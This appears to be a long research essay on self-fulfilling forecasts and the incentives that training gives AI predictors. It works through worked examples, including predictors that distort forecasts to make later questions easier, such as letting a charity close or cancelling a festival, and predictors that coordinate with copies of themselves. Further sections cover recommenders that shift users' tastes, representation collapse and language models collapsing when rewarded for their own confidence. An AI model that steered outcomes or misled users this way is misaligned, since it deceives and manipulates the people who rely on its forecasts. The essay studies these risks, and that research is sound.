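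These experiments show that selection can restore an incentive that is absent from the underlying updates. They provide little evidence of how strong the effect would be in practice. The learners were tiny, direct replications are hard to find, and copying parameters every few steps is much stronger selection than picking one checkpoint a month. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) mentions later studies of recommenders' incentives to change what users want, but also explains that real platforms are hard to check because most of their algorithms are proprietary and harmful changes in users are difficult to establish.

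### How language-model forecasters learn

Reinforcement learning on accuracy is now a common way to improve language-model forecasters, and most published systems use questions that had already been settled. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on past questions from a prediction market. Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025, a period that began after the model's original training data ended. Its score on a test set rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

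*OpenForecaster* explains that old questions are practical for training because waiting weeks for real events would make feedback too slow, and a model has no information about events after its training data ends. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let a model search the web during training, but filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date.

A forecast made in 2026 can't change what happened in 2025. The response function for a settled question is flat, so f′(p) is zero and the influence term vanishes under any training algorithm. Policy gradients, learned values and selection among checkpoints then reward only a better fit to the facts. The choice of score still affects what the model learns, but not through influence on outcomes. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares versions of the same model trained on resolved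 news events with five different proper scores. The version trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error.

At least one system learns from unresolved questions. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave three small open models 500 questions every evening that were due to resolve the next day, such as whether the high in Dallas would be between 84 and 85°F. The following evening, the system looked up the outcomes, calculated Brier scores and updated the models with GRPO. It dropped questions with no available answer, which averaged about 36% over five days. Accuracy generally improved over eight days of training.

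The influence term could return in this set-up, but only if two more conditions held. First, people would have to see the forecasts and react to them. FutureWorld only stores each forecast until the outcome is known, and no forecast could change an outcome such as the weather in Dallas. Second, the update would have to reward predictability. Han and colleagues compare four forecasts of the same outcome, which removes much of that reward unless the rescaling described above restores it.

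*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also uses live events, but separates research from prediction. The system gathers and stores evidence while a question is open. After the event, it trains the part that makes the prediction on that frozen evidence. Chen and colleagues did this partly to stop the model from increasing its reward by producing evidence that already contained the answer. Forecasts made during this training come too late to affect the event. The system also fine-tunes on successful forecasts, which could favour predictable outcomes if people had acted on those forecasts.

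*AlphaBet* (2026) trains a model to forecast the same question on several dates and maximizes the total reward across them. This is harmless because the questions are already resolved. If the questions were live and the forecasts were public and influential, an ordinary policy gradient on the total would also reward an early forecast for making later ones easier. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes forbidding any gradient or model selection that depends on the effects of deployed forecasts.

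### How accurate they are, and who acts on them

AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute had already listed the same limitation.

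Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more recent comparison that used current human forecasts. Ten professional forecasters from the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Many of the strongest systems get their accuracy from research tools and combining several models. Mantic, for instance, outperformed most professional forecasters in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 without fine-tuning. Developers of such systems can still select for influence by keeping the changes that do well in live tournaments. But every entrant in a tournament is scored on the same outcomes, so a more predictable world helps them all. Influence gives an entrant an advantage over its rivals only if it moves an outcome toward that entrant's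 own forecast.

There is much less evidence about who acts on these forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, names FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen as companies that offer AI forecasts. Alexander says politicians are hard to convince, but expects people working on AI safety to be more receptive, and thinks good forecasts about AI could quickly enter their decisions on policy and grants. The companies already offer conditional forecasts, such as how a policy would change crime rates. People ask for conditional forecasts to decide what to do, so these forecasts are more likely to affect events than a forecast of tomorrow's temperature.

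AI forecasts can also have influence through prediction markets. If traders rely on them, the forecasts move the odds, which then shape what other AI systems predict. Han and colleagues let their models read market odds while researching a question, and say this is common practice. For now, any one system probably has little influence on most questions, but its influence would grow if many decision-makers came to trust it.

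In the table, people see the forecasts and act on them unless the questions are already settled.

| Training method | Does it reward more predictable outcomes? |
|---|---|
| Supervised updates on observed outcomes | No |
| Any of the methods below, on settled questions | No |
| Policy gradient, with a separate outcome for each forecast | Yes |
| Comparison of several forecasts on one outcome, without rescaling | Mostly not |
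| Learned value for each possible forecast | Yes |
| Estimated performative gradient | Yes, by design |
| Fine-tuning on successful forecasts | Yes, if it compares forecasts across different outcomes |
| Choosing models by accuracy in use | Yes, if the models face different outcomes |

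## How a predictor trained on past data behaves once its forecasts matter

Most forecasting models learn from settled questions, but people use them on open ones. A language model's training text probably covers bank runs and opinion polls, so the model may have learned that forecasts can change events. But its own forecasts never changed the outcome of a training question, so training neither rewarded nor penalized any particular way of using that information.

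### Rules that agree on every past question

Suppose a charity asks a model how likely its appeal for a new clinic is to reach its target, and plans to publish the answer. Large donors will join only if the forecast is at least 50%. The appeal has an 80% chance with them and a 30% chance without them, so a forecast of either 80% or 30% would be self-fulfilling. The model was trained on past appeals, which it couldn't affect, and 45% of those similar to this one succeeded. The table shows four rules it might have learned.

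| Rule | Forecast for a similar past appeal | Forecast for the new appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the forecast's own effects | 45% | Depends on what the model assumes donors will read |
| Give a forecast that will be accurate once published | 45% | 30% or 80% |
| Give the forecast with the best expected score | 45% | 80% |
| Give the forecast that leads to the best total score on this and later questions | 45% | Depends on the later questions |

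Training on past appeals can't favour one of these four rules for its accuracy, because they all give the same answers on those appeals. Hudson and Treutlein named their post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* after this problem. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists it among the ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even if no gradient rewarded doing so.

A consequence-blind model ignores the effects of its own forecast, but its prediction still depends on an assumption about what the donors will read. It may take into account that a forecasting system will advise the charity without identifying itself as that system. If it assigns a 20% chance to the system announcing 50% or more, it will forecast a 40% chance that the appeal succeeds. The donors then stay away, and the real chance is 30%. If it assigns a 60% chance to such an announcement, it will forecast 60%, the donors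 will join, and the real chance will be 80%. So a consequence-blind model can be wrong, and its forecast still affects the appeal, but it has no tendency to pick a forecast for its effects.

Hudson and Treutlein think this reasoning is relatively safe, though someone still has to decide what the model should assume about the published forecast. They worry more about a blind model that works out the published forecast by simulating the forecasting system in detail. The simulated system would simulate another copy, and so on, until the model reached a fixed point that nobody could predict. They still think this could be safer than a model that chooses its fixed point to serve an objective.

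A consequence-aware model takes the effects of its forecast into account, but it may simply report what it believes rather than maximize its score. Hudson and Treutlein give some reason to expect truthful reporting. Both approaches require the model to estimate probabilities, but maximizing the score also requires it to work out which report would score best. Under a proper score, that extra step never improved a forecast in training, so a training process that favours simple solutions should tend to leave it out.

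I expect this argument to count somewhat against deliberate exaggeration, but it doesn't determine whether a truthful model should predict 30% or 80%.

Both predictions are truthful, so truthfulness alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. Hudson and Treutlein expect a myopic, consequence-aware oracle to give the first fixed point it finds or, if it notices several, the one with the highest expected accuracy.

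A model could also aim to make its earlier forecasts look accurate in hindsight. Suppose the charity later asks the same model how to run the last week of the appeal. It would give helpful advice if it had forecast 80% and poor advice if it had forecast 30%. Hudson and Treutlein note that training data offer no chance to influence an outcome after forecasting it, so this model would do exactly as well in training as one that aims only for accuracy at the time of the forecast.

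### Giving up accuracy today for an easier question tomorrow

A myopic predictor optimizes only the score of its present forecast, while a non-myopic one may give a forecast that scores worse now if doing so makes later questions easier.

Suppose someone asks a predictor on Thursday whether it will rain heavily on Saturday, and on Friday whether Saturday's street festival will draw more than a thousand people. The chance of heavy rain is 40% whatever the predictor says. The organizers will cancel the festival if the rain forecast is 60% or higher, and if it goes ahead, the chance of a large crowd is 50%. These are the expected quadratic scores:

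| Thursday's forecast | Thursday's score | Friday's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (honest) | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
| 60% (false) | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.44 |

A myopic predictor forecasts 40%, but one that maximizes its total score forecasts 60%, because that cancels the festival and makes Friday's answer certain. The false forecast raises the predictor's expected total score whenever Friday's score has more than 16% of the weight of Thursday's.

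Someone who kept records would eventually notice that heavy rain followed this predictor's 60% forecasts only 40% of the time. But when there are two fixed points, a predictor can make later questions easier without giving a false forecast. Suppose the charity will close if its appeal fails, and users will later ask ten yes-or-no questions about its work. Each question is a coin toss if the charity survives and has a certain answer if it closes. Announcing a 30% chance of success instead of 80% lowers the expected score on the appeal from 0.68 to 0.58, but raises the expected total on the ten later questions from 6.0 to 8.5. A non-myopic predictor would therefore announce 30%, and the charity would probably close, whereas a myopic predictor that maximized its score on the appeal would announce 80%.

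During training on past data, forecasts don't change which questions come next or how they turn out, so sacrificing accuracy on one forecast never improves a predictor's overall score. Hudson and Treutlein think myopia, in which a predictor optimizes only its current forecast, may well be the default result, but they know of no way to guarantee it or check for it. They consider myopia probably necessary for a safe oracle and perhaps close to sufficient. They also mention a hybrid that is normally myopic but uses later questions to choose between fixed points. This hybrid would close the charity too, though they doubt that training would produce it.

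Developers might instead try to limit a predictor's objective to a short period. Hudson and Treutlein are not optimistic about this for forecasting. If forecasts still open at the end of the period count toward the score, the predictor can raise its score by immediately changing how likely the predicted outcomes look. If only resolved forecasts count, every question has to resolve within the period, which rules out most long-range forecasting unless someone can chain many short forecasts together.

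### Reasoning about copies

A predictor that reasons causally considers only the effects of its own forecast, while one that reasons acausally also considers what its choice indicates about the choices of similar systems. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but the two will choose alike, so an acausal reasoner cooperates.

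For the charity's question alone, causal and acausal reasoning both lead a score-maximizing predictor to 80%. They can differ when it answers many questions. Suppose a predictor gets a new question every day, and each takes a month to resolve. Suppose also that distorting today's forecast lowers its score by 0.08 points but makes yesterday's question easier to predict, raising that forecast's score by 0.50. A myopic predictor that reasons causally stays honest, because the benefit goes to a different forecast. One that reasons acausally may expect tomorrow's copy to make the same choice it makes today. If it distorts today's forecast, it expects the copy's distortion to raise today's score by 0.50, for a net gain of 0.42. Hudson and Treutlein therefore warn that acausal reasoning can cancel the benefits of myopia.

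One hope is that training on past data will produce a predictor that reasons causally, since past outcomes stay the same whatever any copy of the predictor forecasts. But a capable acausal reasoner would have made the same forecasts on those questions, so the training data can't rule out acausal reasoning.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two models give the same answers to a set of decision-theory puzzles, including the prisoner's dilemma between copies. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. This is only weak evidence about forecasting. Models might cooperate because their training text describes people cooperating with others like themselves, and distorting a probability to help a copy is a much stranger thing to do.

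### Choosing the more predictable story by mistake

A predictor could also favour predictable outcomes because of a reasoning error. Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, describes a predictor that imagines each possible answer and judges how plausible the resulting scenario seems. If a likely answer would cause something that seemed unlikely, the predictor should usually raise its estimate of the consequence. The error is to lower its estimate of the answer instead, which lets the consequences of a forecast influence the forecast.

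Suppose a model has to name the winner of a design contest and then predict an article about the firm it named. Firm A has a 60% chance of winning and Firm B has 40%. A win for A could lead to any of 100 equally likely articles, and a win for B to any of 20. Each combination of winner and article therefore has a probability of 0.6% for A and 2% for B. A model that compares single combinations will name B, although A is more likely to win. This gives it a more predictable article to predict, even though nothing rewarded it for making the article predictable.

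Byrnes had thought this problem very important two years earlier, when looking for a firm guarantee that a pure predictor would not manipulate people. By 2021, Byrnes saw it as one of many reasoning errors that would appear early in training and gradually disappear. This seems right for errors that ordinary text would expose. A model that compared single stories would assign too little probability to any word that many different sentences could follow, and training would repeatedly correct this error. Training may correct it less reliably when a model works through a few long scenarios before answering, since people who reason this way often make the same mistake.

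### Whether a predictor would start to act on the world

Byrnes also asks whether a predictor could start choosing its computations for their effects outside the program ("4th-wall-breaking processing"). A loose precedent is that some people who suspect they live in a simulation may try to influence whoever runs it, although nothing in their lives trained them to do so.

Byrnes is mildly optimistic that a predictor would not make this leap. Training can reinforce a habit gradually only if a little of it improves the score. When a language model learns to guess the next word of a text, someone has already written that word, so trying to influence the world a little wouldn't improve the guess.

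In the comments, a critic replies that training could produce such behaviour just because a model that has it is simpler. Byrnes answers that a robot needs to plan to do its job but a predictor doesn't, so a predictor that can't plan real-world actions should be simpler and score equally well. The critic thinks planning requires little beyond the abilities a good predictor needs anyway, such as modelling the world and searching through strategies. Byrnes disagrees, though without great confidence. The disagreement is important, but a definition of simplicity alone won't settle it, because the answer depends on how real networks represent these abilities.

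Langosco, in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, agrees with the critic on the larger question. A consequentialist here considers a wide range of actions and takes whichever best serves its objective. Langosco points out that even a predictor trained on fixed data makes many internal choices, such as which inputs to attend to and when to stop computing, and that training shapes all of them to improve accuracy. Langosco's default assumption is that if the predictor later becomes able to manipulate its readers or take over more computing power, it will generalize to using those abilities for accuracy too, but Langosco is not confident that this will happen.

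A commenter objects that Langosco starts with a perfect consequentialist trapped in a box without explaining how training would produce one. A perfect consequentialist would have to develop from imperfect ones, which would sometimes mistake training for real use. Suppose a model makes this mistake on 1% of its training questions and distorts those forecasts by 20 percentage points. This lowers its average quadratic score by only 0.0008, but nothing offsets the loss, so gradient descent should gradually remove the habit.

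Langosco replies that an early model would not yet have learned how to manipulate anyone, and a later one would have learned when to refrain. The commenter is not convinced, because a model that predicts well in training and always shows a picture of a paperclip afterwards would also get a perfect training score, yet nobody expects training to produce it. This is a fair point, but Langosco has at least given a reason to expect consequentialism in particular, which is that a general ability to pursue accuracy is useful during training.

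The commenter's argument works best against predictors that sacrifice accuracy, and less well when several forecasts would be accurate. If a model treated a past appeal as live and forecast 80% instead of 45%, training would penalize it. For a live appeal, however, 80% is a correct forecast, so a supervised update on the outcome does not, on average, move the model toward 30%.

Past data can also contain the effects of earlier forecasts. In an example from Byrnes, investors secretly watch a model's forecasts of share prices. They buy when it forecasts a rise and do nothing when it forecasts a fall. Their purchases make the forecasts of a rise come true more often, so the model gradually stops forecasting falls. Byrnes suggests giving the model information about what people did with its forecasts, so it can learn that their purchases raised the price. As people rely more on AI forecasts, records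 of past events will include more outcomes that those forecasts influenced, and future models may learn from these records without information about that influence.

### Fixed points without self-awareness

One suggested safeguard against self-fulfilling forecasts is to keep a predictor from recognizing itself in its picture of the world. Maxwell (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, argues that this would not be enough, because a predictor can reach such a forecast merely by believing that some system's forecasts always come true.

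Suppose a model with no self-knowledge assumes this about the system that advises the charity. It starts with the case where the system announces 60%. The donors would then join and the real chance would be 80%, so the system's forecast would be wrong. The model changes the announcement to 80%, which matches the real chance. If it had started with 40%, it would have ended at 30%.

Maxwell describes several other routes to the same result:

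- A predictor simulates itself, and the simulation contains further simulations until the innermost one runs out of computing power and crashes. The next one out forecasts what would follow a crash, and each layer after that takes another step toward a fixed point.
- People keep asking the same question, and the predictor learns its previous answer each time.
- Two predictors know nothing about themselves but see each other's forecasts.

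These processes resemble repeated retraining, except that in some of them all the steps happen within a single forecast. The starting point generally determines where they end. They therefore explain how an unaware predictor could produce self-fulfilling forecasts, but not why it would favour predictable ones.

A variant that Maxwell gives in the comments comes closer to explaining such a preference. In it, the predictor revises a whole story about the future until it finds the most plausible one. Maxwell admits that this search may not always reach a fixed point. If it does, and the predictor compares single stories, it can make the same error as the model in the design contest. If the charity's adviser seems equally likely to say 30% or 80%, the most plausible single story is that it says 80% and the appeal succeeds. The predictor would then choose the more predictable fixed point without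 knowing that it is the adviser and without being rewarded for that choice.

### Predictors with no preference among outcomes

The most hopeful account of what prediction training might produce is *One path to coherence*, by the pseudonymous AI safety writer porby. It describes an ideal predictor that only narrows down the possibilities to fit the information it receives. The predictor has preferences about which outputs should follow which inputs, but none about the state of the world. If forecasts of 30% and 80% would each prove accurate if made, it has no reason to prefer either.

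porby's ideal predictor would roughly give the forecast it would have given if it didn't know that its own output influenced the event. It could still know that some forecaster had influence, but it would treat that forecaster as unknown. For the charity, this amounts to the consequence-blind forecast of 40% or 60%, depending on what it expects an unknown forecaster to say. The ideal predictor would not steer the appeal, but it would not be accurate either.

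porby also gives a reason why a nearly ideal predictor might become more ideal over time. A model trained on text learns an enormous number of dependencies between inputs and outputs. Suppose it also has a slight preference for futures in which people make money. Acting on that preference would make it worse at predicting stories about bankruptcy, and would conflict with much else that it has learned. If some process pushes the model toward simple and consistent behaviour, the easiest change is to drop the stray preference.

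This argument is weakest when a forecast affects its own outcome, which is the case that matters here. porby acknowledges in a footnote that the pull toward the ideal seems weaker in that case. Several answers then fit the evidence, so a preference among them conflicts with less of what the model has learned. A model could prefer 80% for the charity and still predict every bankruptcy story perfectly. porby also doesn't claim that ordinary training reaches the ideal, and warns that competition could favour systems that pursue outcomes in the world. Someone could also build such a system around an ideal predictor without changing the predictor.

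In a later *FAQ* on these "goal agnostic" systems, porby argues that they would still be a more forgiving foundation for advanced AI, because developers could build on them step by step instead of having to give a powerful optimizer the right values on the first attempt.

### Telling language models that markets react

In *Reflexivity as Prompt*, Park (2026) gave three language models an account of the investor George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which holds that investors' beliefs move prices, and prices in turn change the companies they are valuing. For example, a rising share price makes it easier for a company to raise money and grow.

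The models forecast whether the US stock market would rise or fall in the next month, for 144 months around the dot-com bubble and the 2008 financial crisis. Park removed the dates and rescaled the prices so that the models were less likely to recognize the periods. Every prompt described the stages of a boom and bust. The simplest prompt added only past prices, and the fullest also included company earnings, the theory, and an explanation of how the theory applied at each stage. The table gives the share of months in which each model got the direction right.

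| Model | 36 months of history, prices only | 36 months, full theory | 60 months of history, prices only | 60 months, full theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.9% | 50.7% | 52.8% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.2% | 56.9% | 56.2% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.9% | 56.9% | 54.9% | 59.0% |

Park regards the differences between the models as informative rather than noise. That is hard to establish from 144 months, which give each percentage a standard error of about four points. Adding an explanation of the feedback itself to a prompt that already had prices and earnings also had a small effect, changing accuracy by between −2.0 and +3.4 points.

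The experiment tests whether models can use a theory of feedback between investors and prices, not whether they account for their own influence. The months were long past, so no forecast could move the market, and Park leaves the case where the forecaster is a participant to future work. A more direct test could give a model the charity's question, tell it how donors will respond to each forecast, and ask only for a probability. Researchers would learn little from a single answer of 80%, because a truthful model might also give it. They would have to change which of the two fixed points was more predictable and see whether the model's answers changed as well.

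## Experiments on systems that can make their own targets easier

A question like the charity's would test a model that has finished training. Researchers have also trained systems that can change what they are scored against, and some of these systems made their targets easier. The evidence is strongest when the target is part of the system itself, and there is much less of it when the target is something that happens to people.

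### Networks that predict their own representations

An image network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, which a simple program can then use to tell dogs from cats. One way to train such a network without labels is to take two crops of the same photograph and have the network predict one crop's representation from the other's. This is meant to make the representations capture what the crops share, such as the dog in both. But the network also produces the target, so it can make its predictions perfect by giving every picture the same representation. This failure, called *representation collapse*, makes the representations useless for telling pictures apart.

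Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, trained a system of this kind called SimSiam on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. With a stop-gradient on the target, a simple classifier using the learned representation was right 67.7% of the time. When they removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 0.1%, the same as guessing. The training loss had quickly reached its lowest possible value, and the network gave the same output for every picture.

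A version with one number per picture shows why. Let each crop be a number x, and let the network represent it as wx. A second part of the network, the predictor, multiplies this by p to guess the representation of the other crop. If the crops have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the average squared error is

w² (1 − 1.6p + p²)

The best predictor is p = 0.8, with an error of 0.36w². An update that follows the whole gradient can always reduce this error by shrinking w, until w is zero and every picture looks the same. With a stop-gradient, the average update to w at p = 0.8 is zero, because a smaller w would make the guess too small for a target that the update treats as fixed. All the pressure to shrink w therefore comes from w's effect on the target, which corresponds to the influence term in forecasting.

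The example also shows why the predictor matters. Without one, p is fixed at 1, and w shrinks even with a stop-gradient, at half the full rate. Chen and He found that removing the predictor from the real system also reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) proved that, under a technical condition, the weights of a simple linear network shrink to zero without a stop-gradient. It also reported that removing either the stop-gradient or the predictor collapses BYOL, the system that SimSiam simplified. *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Ponce, Terver and colleagues, 2025) proved the linear result with fewer assumptions. It also showed that training with a stop-gradient generally doesn't minimize the original error, or any other smooth function. Such training can still settle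 on a useful solution, much as retraining a forecaster can settle on a stable forecast that doesn't have the best score.

A stop-gradient does not always prevent collapse. In BYOL, introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020), the target comes from a second network whose weights slowly follow those of the first. BYOL reached 72.5% accuracy on ImageNet in their comparison runs. When the second network copied the first at every step, accuracy fell to 0.3%, even with the stop-gradient. Making the predictor learn faster brought accuracy back up to 66.5% without the slow copy. Grill and colleagues think the slow copy helps mainly because it gives the predictor time to keep up. They also tried using a fixed network with random weights as the target, so that training couldn't affect it. The system didn't collapse, but its accuracy was only 18.8%.

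Newer systems often keep the incentive to collapse but penalize collapse itself. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) dropped the stop-gradient and added a penalty that grows as the representations depart from a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. A constant representation incurs a large penalty. Their method reached 79% on ImageNet with a large network. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses the same kind of penalty in a model that learns from video to predict its next representation, and then plans actions in simulated control tasks.

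LeJEPA's penalty can miss partial collapse. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) searched for batches of 256 representations that had a low penalty but used only some of the 64 available dimensions. A statistical test based on the penalty accepted every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Their replacement penalty rejected all of these batches. On ImageNet, it also matched the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in less than a quarter of the training time, and finished 1.8 percentage points higher. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) addresses a related problem in models that predict an environment. These models can avoid total collapse but still lose information about what causes what.

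Together these results are strong evidence that gradient descent simplifies a target when the gradient passes through it. The gradient rarely passes through a forecaster's influence on the world. For example, a bank-run forecast can change what depositors do, but training the forecaster doesn't involve differentiating through their decisions, so the stop-gradient that Chen and He had to add is there by default.

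### Networks that predict their own internal states

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, gave classifiers a second task on top of their main one. Each network also had to predict the activations of some of its own hidden neurons, meaning the numbers those neurons produced for the current input. The loss was

(main weight) × classification loss + (self-modelling weight) × average of (predicted − actual activation)²

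The gradient passed through both the predictions and the activations, so a network could reduce its prediction error by predicting better or by becoming easier to predict. The researchers trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small colour photographs and the sentiment of film reviews, with ten runs of each version.

On all three tasks, the self-modelling networks were simpler by two measures. The weights in their last layer were less spread out, and they had a lower *real log canonical threshold*, which estimates roughly how many parameters a network effectively uses. Giving self-modelling more weight in training usually strengthened the effect. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed, though it rose slightly for film reviews. The exceptions were the two smallest digit networks, which learned the digits badly when the self-modelling weight was 20 or 50.

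Their main task probably kept these networks from collapsing. A hidden layer that was the same for every picture would be perfectly predictable, but the network couldn't tell a 3 from an 8. In the smallest networks, self-modelling seems to have had enough weight to interfere with recognizing the digits.

Premakumar and colleagues conclude that the networks learned to make themselves easier to model. That is plausible, but an extra task can simplify a network for other reasons, and the two measures describe complexity, not predictability. The paper doesn't report the obvious control, a network that predicts its own activations with a stop-gradient on those targets. If that network became just as simple, the incentive to be predictable would not be the cause. The paper also suggests that self-modelling networks would be easier for other agents to predict. This would be relevant to cooperation,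 but it has not yet been tested.

In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), networks predict how changes to their internal structure will affect their performance, instead of predicting their current state.

### Language models rewarded for their own confidence

Developers often train language models to reason by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. This requires an answer key, so some researchers have instead rewarded a model for its confidence. A common method is to sample several answers to the same problem and reward each one that agrees with the majority. The target is then the model's own output, which the model controls completely.

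Rewarding a model for confidence or for agreeing with its own majority answer works well at first. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that rewarding low entropy improved reasoning without an answer key. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 problems. Early in training, rewarding agreement with the majority did as well as or better than rewarding correct answers on three sets of competition problems. A model that gets a problem right 60% of the time would do better by always giving its most common answer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), rewarding low entropy helps only if the model already gives good solutions a fair probability and is more confident when it is right.

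The reward doesn't depend on whether the favourite answer is correct. Suppose a problem has two possible answers, the model gives one of them with probability p, and each vote uses three samples. The average share of samples that agree with the majority is

1 − p(1 − p)

This is 0.76 when p is 60% and 1 when p is 100%. In the simplest form of the method, the average update equals the slope of this curve, so training pushes the model toward certainty in whichever answer it already gives the higher probability.

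He et al. derive how fast the majority answer's share can grow. Real updates stop short of their optimum, but one that reached it would multiply the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the previous model. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 60% would rise to 80%, 92% and 97% over three such updates.

He et al. compared five confidence rewards and tuned four settings for each. With longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and nearly every version eventually got worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

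The way a model failed depended on how the reward measured confidence. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token answer has a probability of 35% and a 100-token answer has 0.003%, so the model learned to write answers that were too short. Rewards that averaged confidence over the tokens produced padding and repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model rewarded for low entropy ended up producing the same character whatever the prompt. The paper's own reward, self-certainty, avoided this. Work by He and colleagues also found that self-certainty held up better than most rewards, but saw the same rise and fall.

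He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately. In 22 cases it only became surer of its initial answer, right or wrong. In the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong. But they also trained it on six problems where the answers with the highest reward were mostly wrong, and each time it learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Becoming more decisive can apparently help the model on problems where the answers it is confident in tend to be right, even if the answers rewarded most in training were mostly wrong.

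#### Why more problems make collapse more likely

He et al. found that training on 128 problems or fewer was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that this happens because some parameters affect a single problem, while others act as a shared bias that shifts all answers in the same direction, such as toward "yes". With N problems, the parameters specific to each problem get only 1/N of the training, but every problem trains the shared bias. A larger N therefore gives the bias more time to grow before the model's answers to individual problems settle.

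In Ding's mathematical model, collapse begins at roughly

N = ln(1/δ) / (λ² G)

problems. Here δ is the size of the random imbalance that starts the bias, λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and G is larger when the model is less sure at the start. Suppose the model begins with about 62% confidence in its preferred answer to each problem. With the threshold that Ding's simulations gave, collapse starts at about 130 problems if λ is 0.2, and at about 500 if λ is 0.1. If the model begins with more than 79% confidence in every answer, a small shared bias shrinks and there is no collapse at any N.

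Ding also tested the idea in a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The theory was less good at forecasting individual runs, ranking them by risk but underestimating how often they would collapse.

These experiments come closest to the feared outcome, in which a system rewarded for predictability settles into a dull and useless state. However, they rewarded the model for certainty itself, not for matching an outcome that something else determined, so any answer it gave counted as a correct forecast. An outside check seems to help. He et al. report early evidence that models rewarded for passing a verification step keep improving without the same collapse.

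### Recommender systems

Critics of recommender systems often say that these systems make people more predictable. Doing so can help a video recommender, since it is easy to choose videos for a viewer who always wants the same thing.

Simulations, including the news-site experiment by Krueger and colleagues, show that this incentive can change a system's behavior. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see. They argue that a recommender trained for long-run engagement has a direct incentive to make people's tastes easier to satisfy. In their simulations, penalizing shifts outside the range the designers considered safe reduced this manipulation while keeping users engaged.

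Someone who enjoys almost anything is easy to satisfy, but their next choice may be hard to predict. In both simulations, the researchers also wrote the rules for how users change, so the results show what a recommender could learn to do if people changed that way.

Evidence from real users is much harder to get. King and Mertens list product recommendation among the areas where other writers have noticed self-fulfilling predictions, but they don't measure the effect. Rising accuracy alone wouldn't show that a recommender had made its users more predictable. Suppose it predicts a viewer's next topic correctly 10% of the time in the first week and 50% of the time a year later. The viewer may have narrowed from ten topics to two, or may always have preferred those two while the recommender's estimates of their tastes slowly improved. To distinguish these explanations, a platform would have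 to randomly assign people to different recommenders and later compare how varied their choices were with recommendations switched off. Until someone publishes such a test, the hypothesis that accuracy training makes real users more predictable is reasonable but has little direct support.

### Medical models that stay accurate while doing harm

A risk model can make patients' outcomes worse and easier to predict without any incentive to do so. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its unpleasant side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with better forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy,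 so the hospital stops treating the patients who would have benefited most.

Some invented numbers show what happens to accuracy. Half the patients have slow tumours and half have fast ones.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Average survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.70 |

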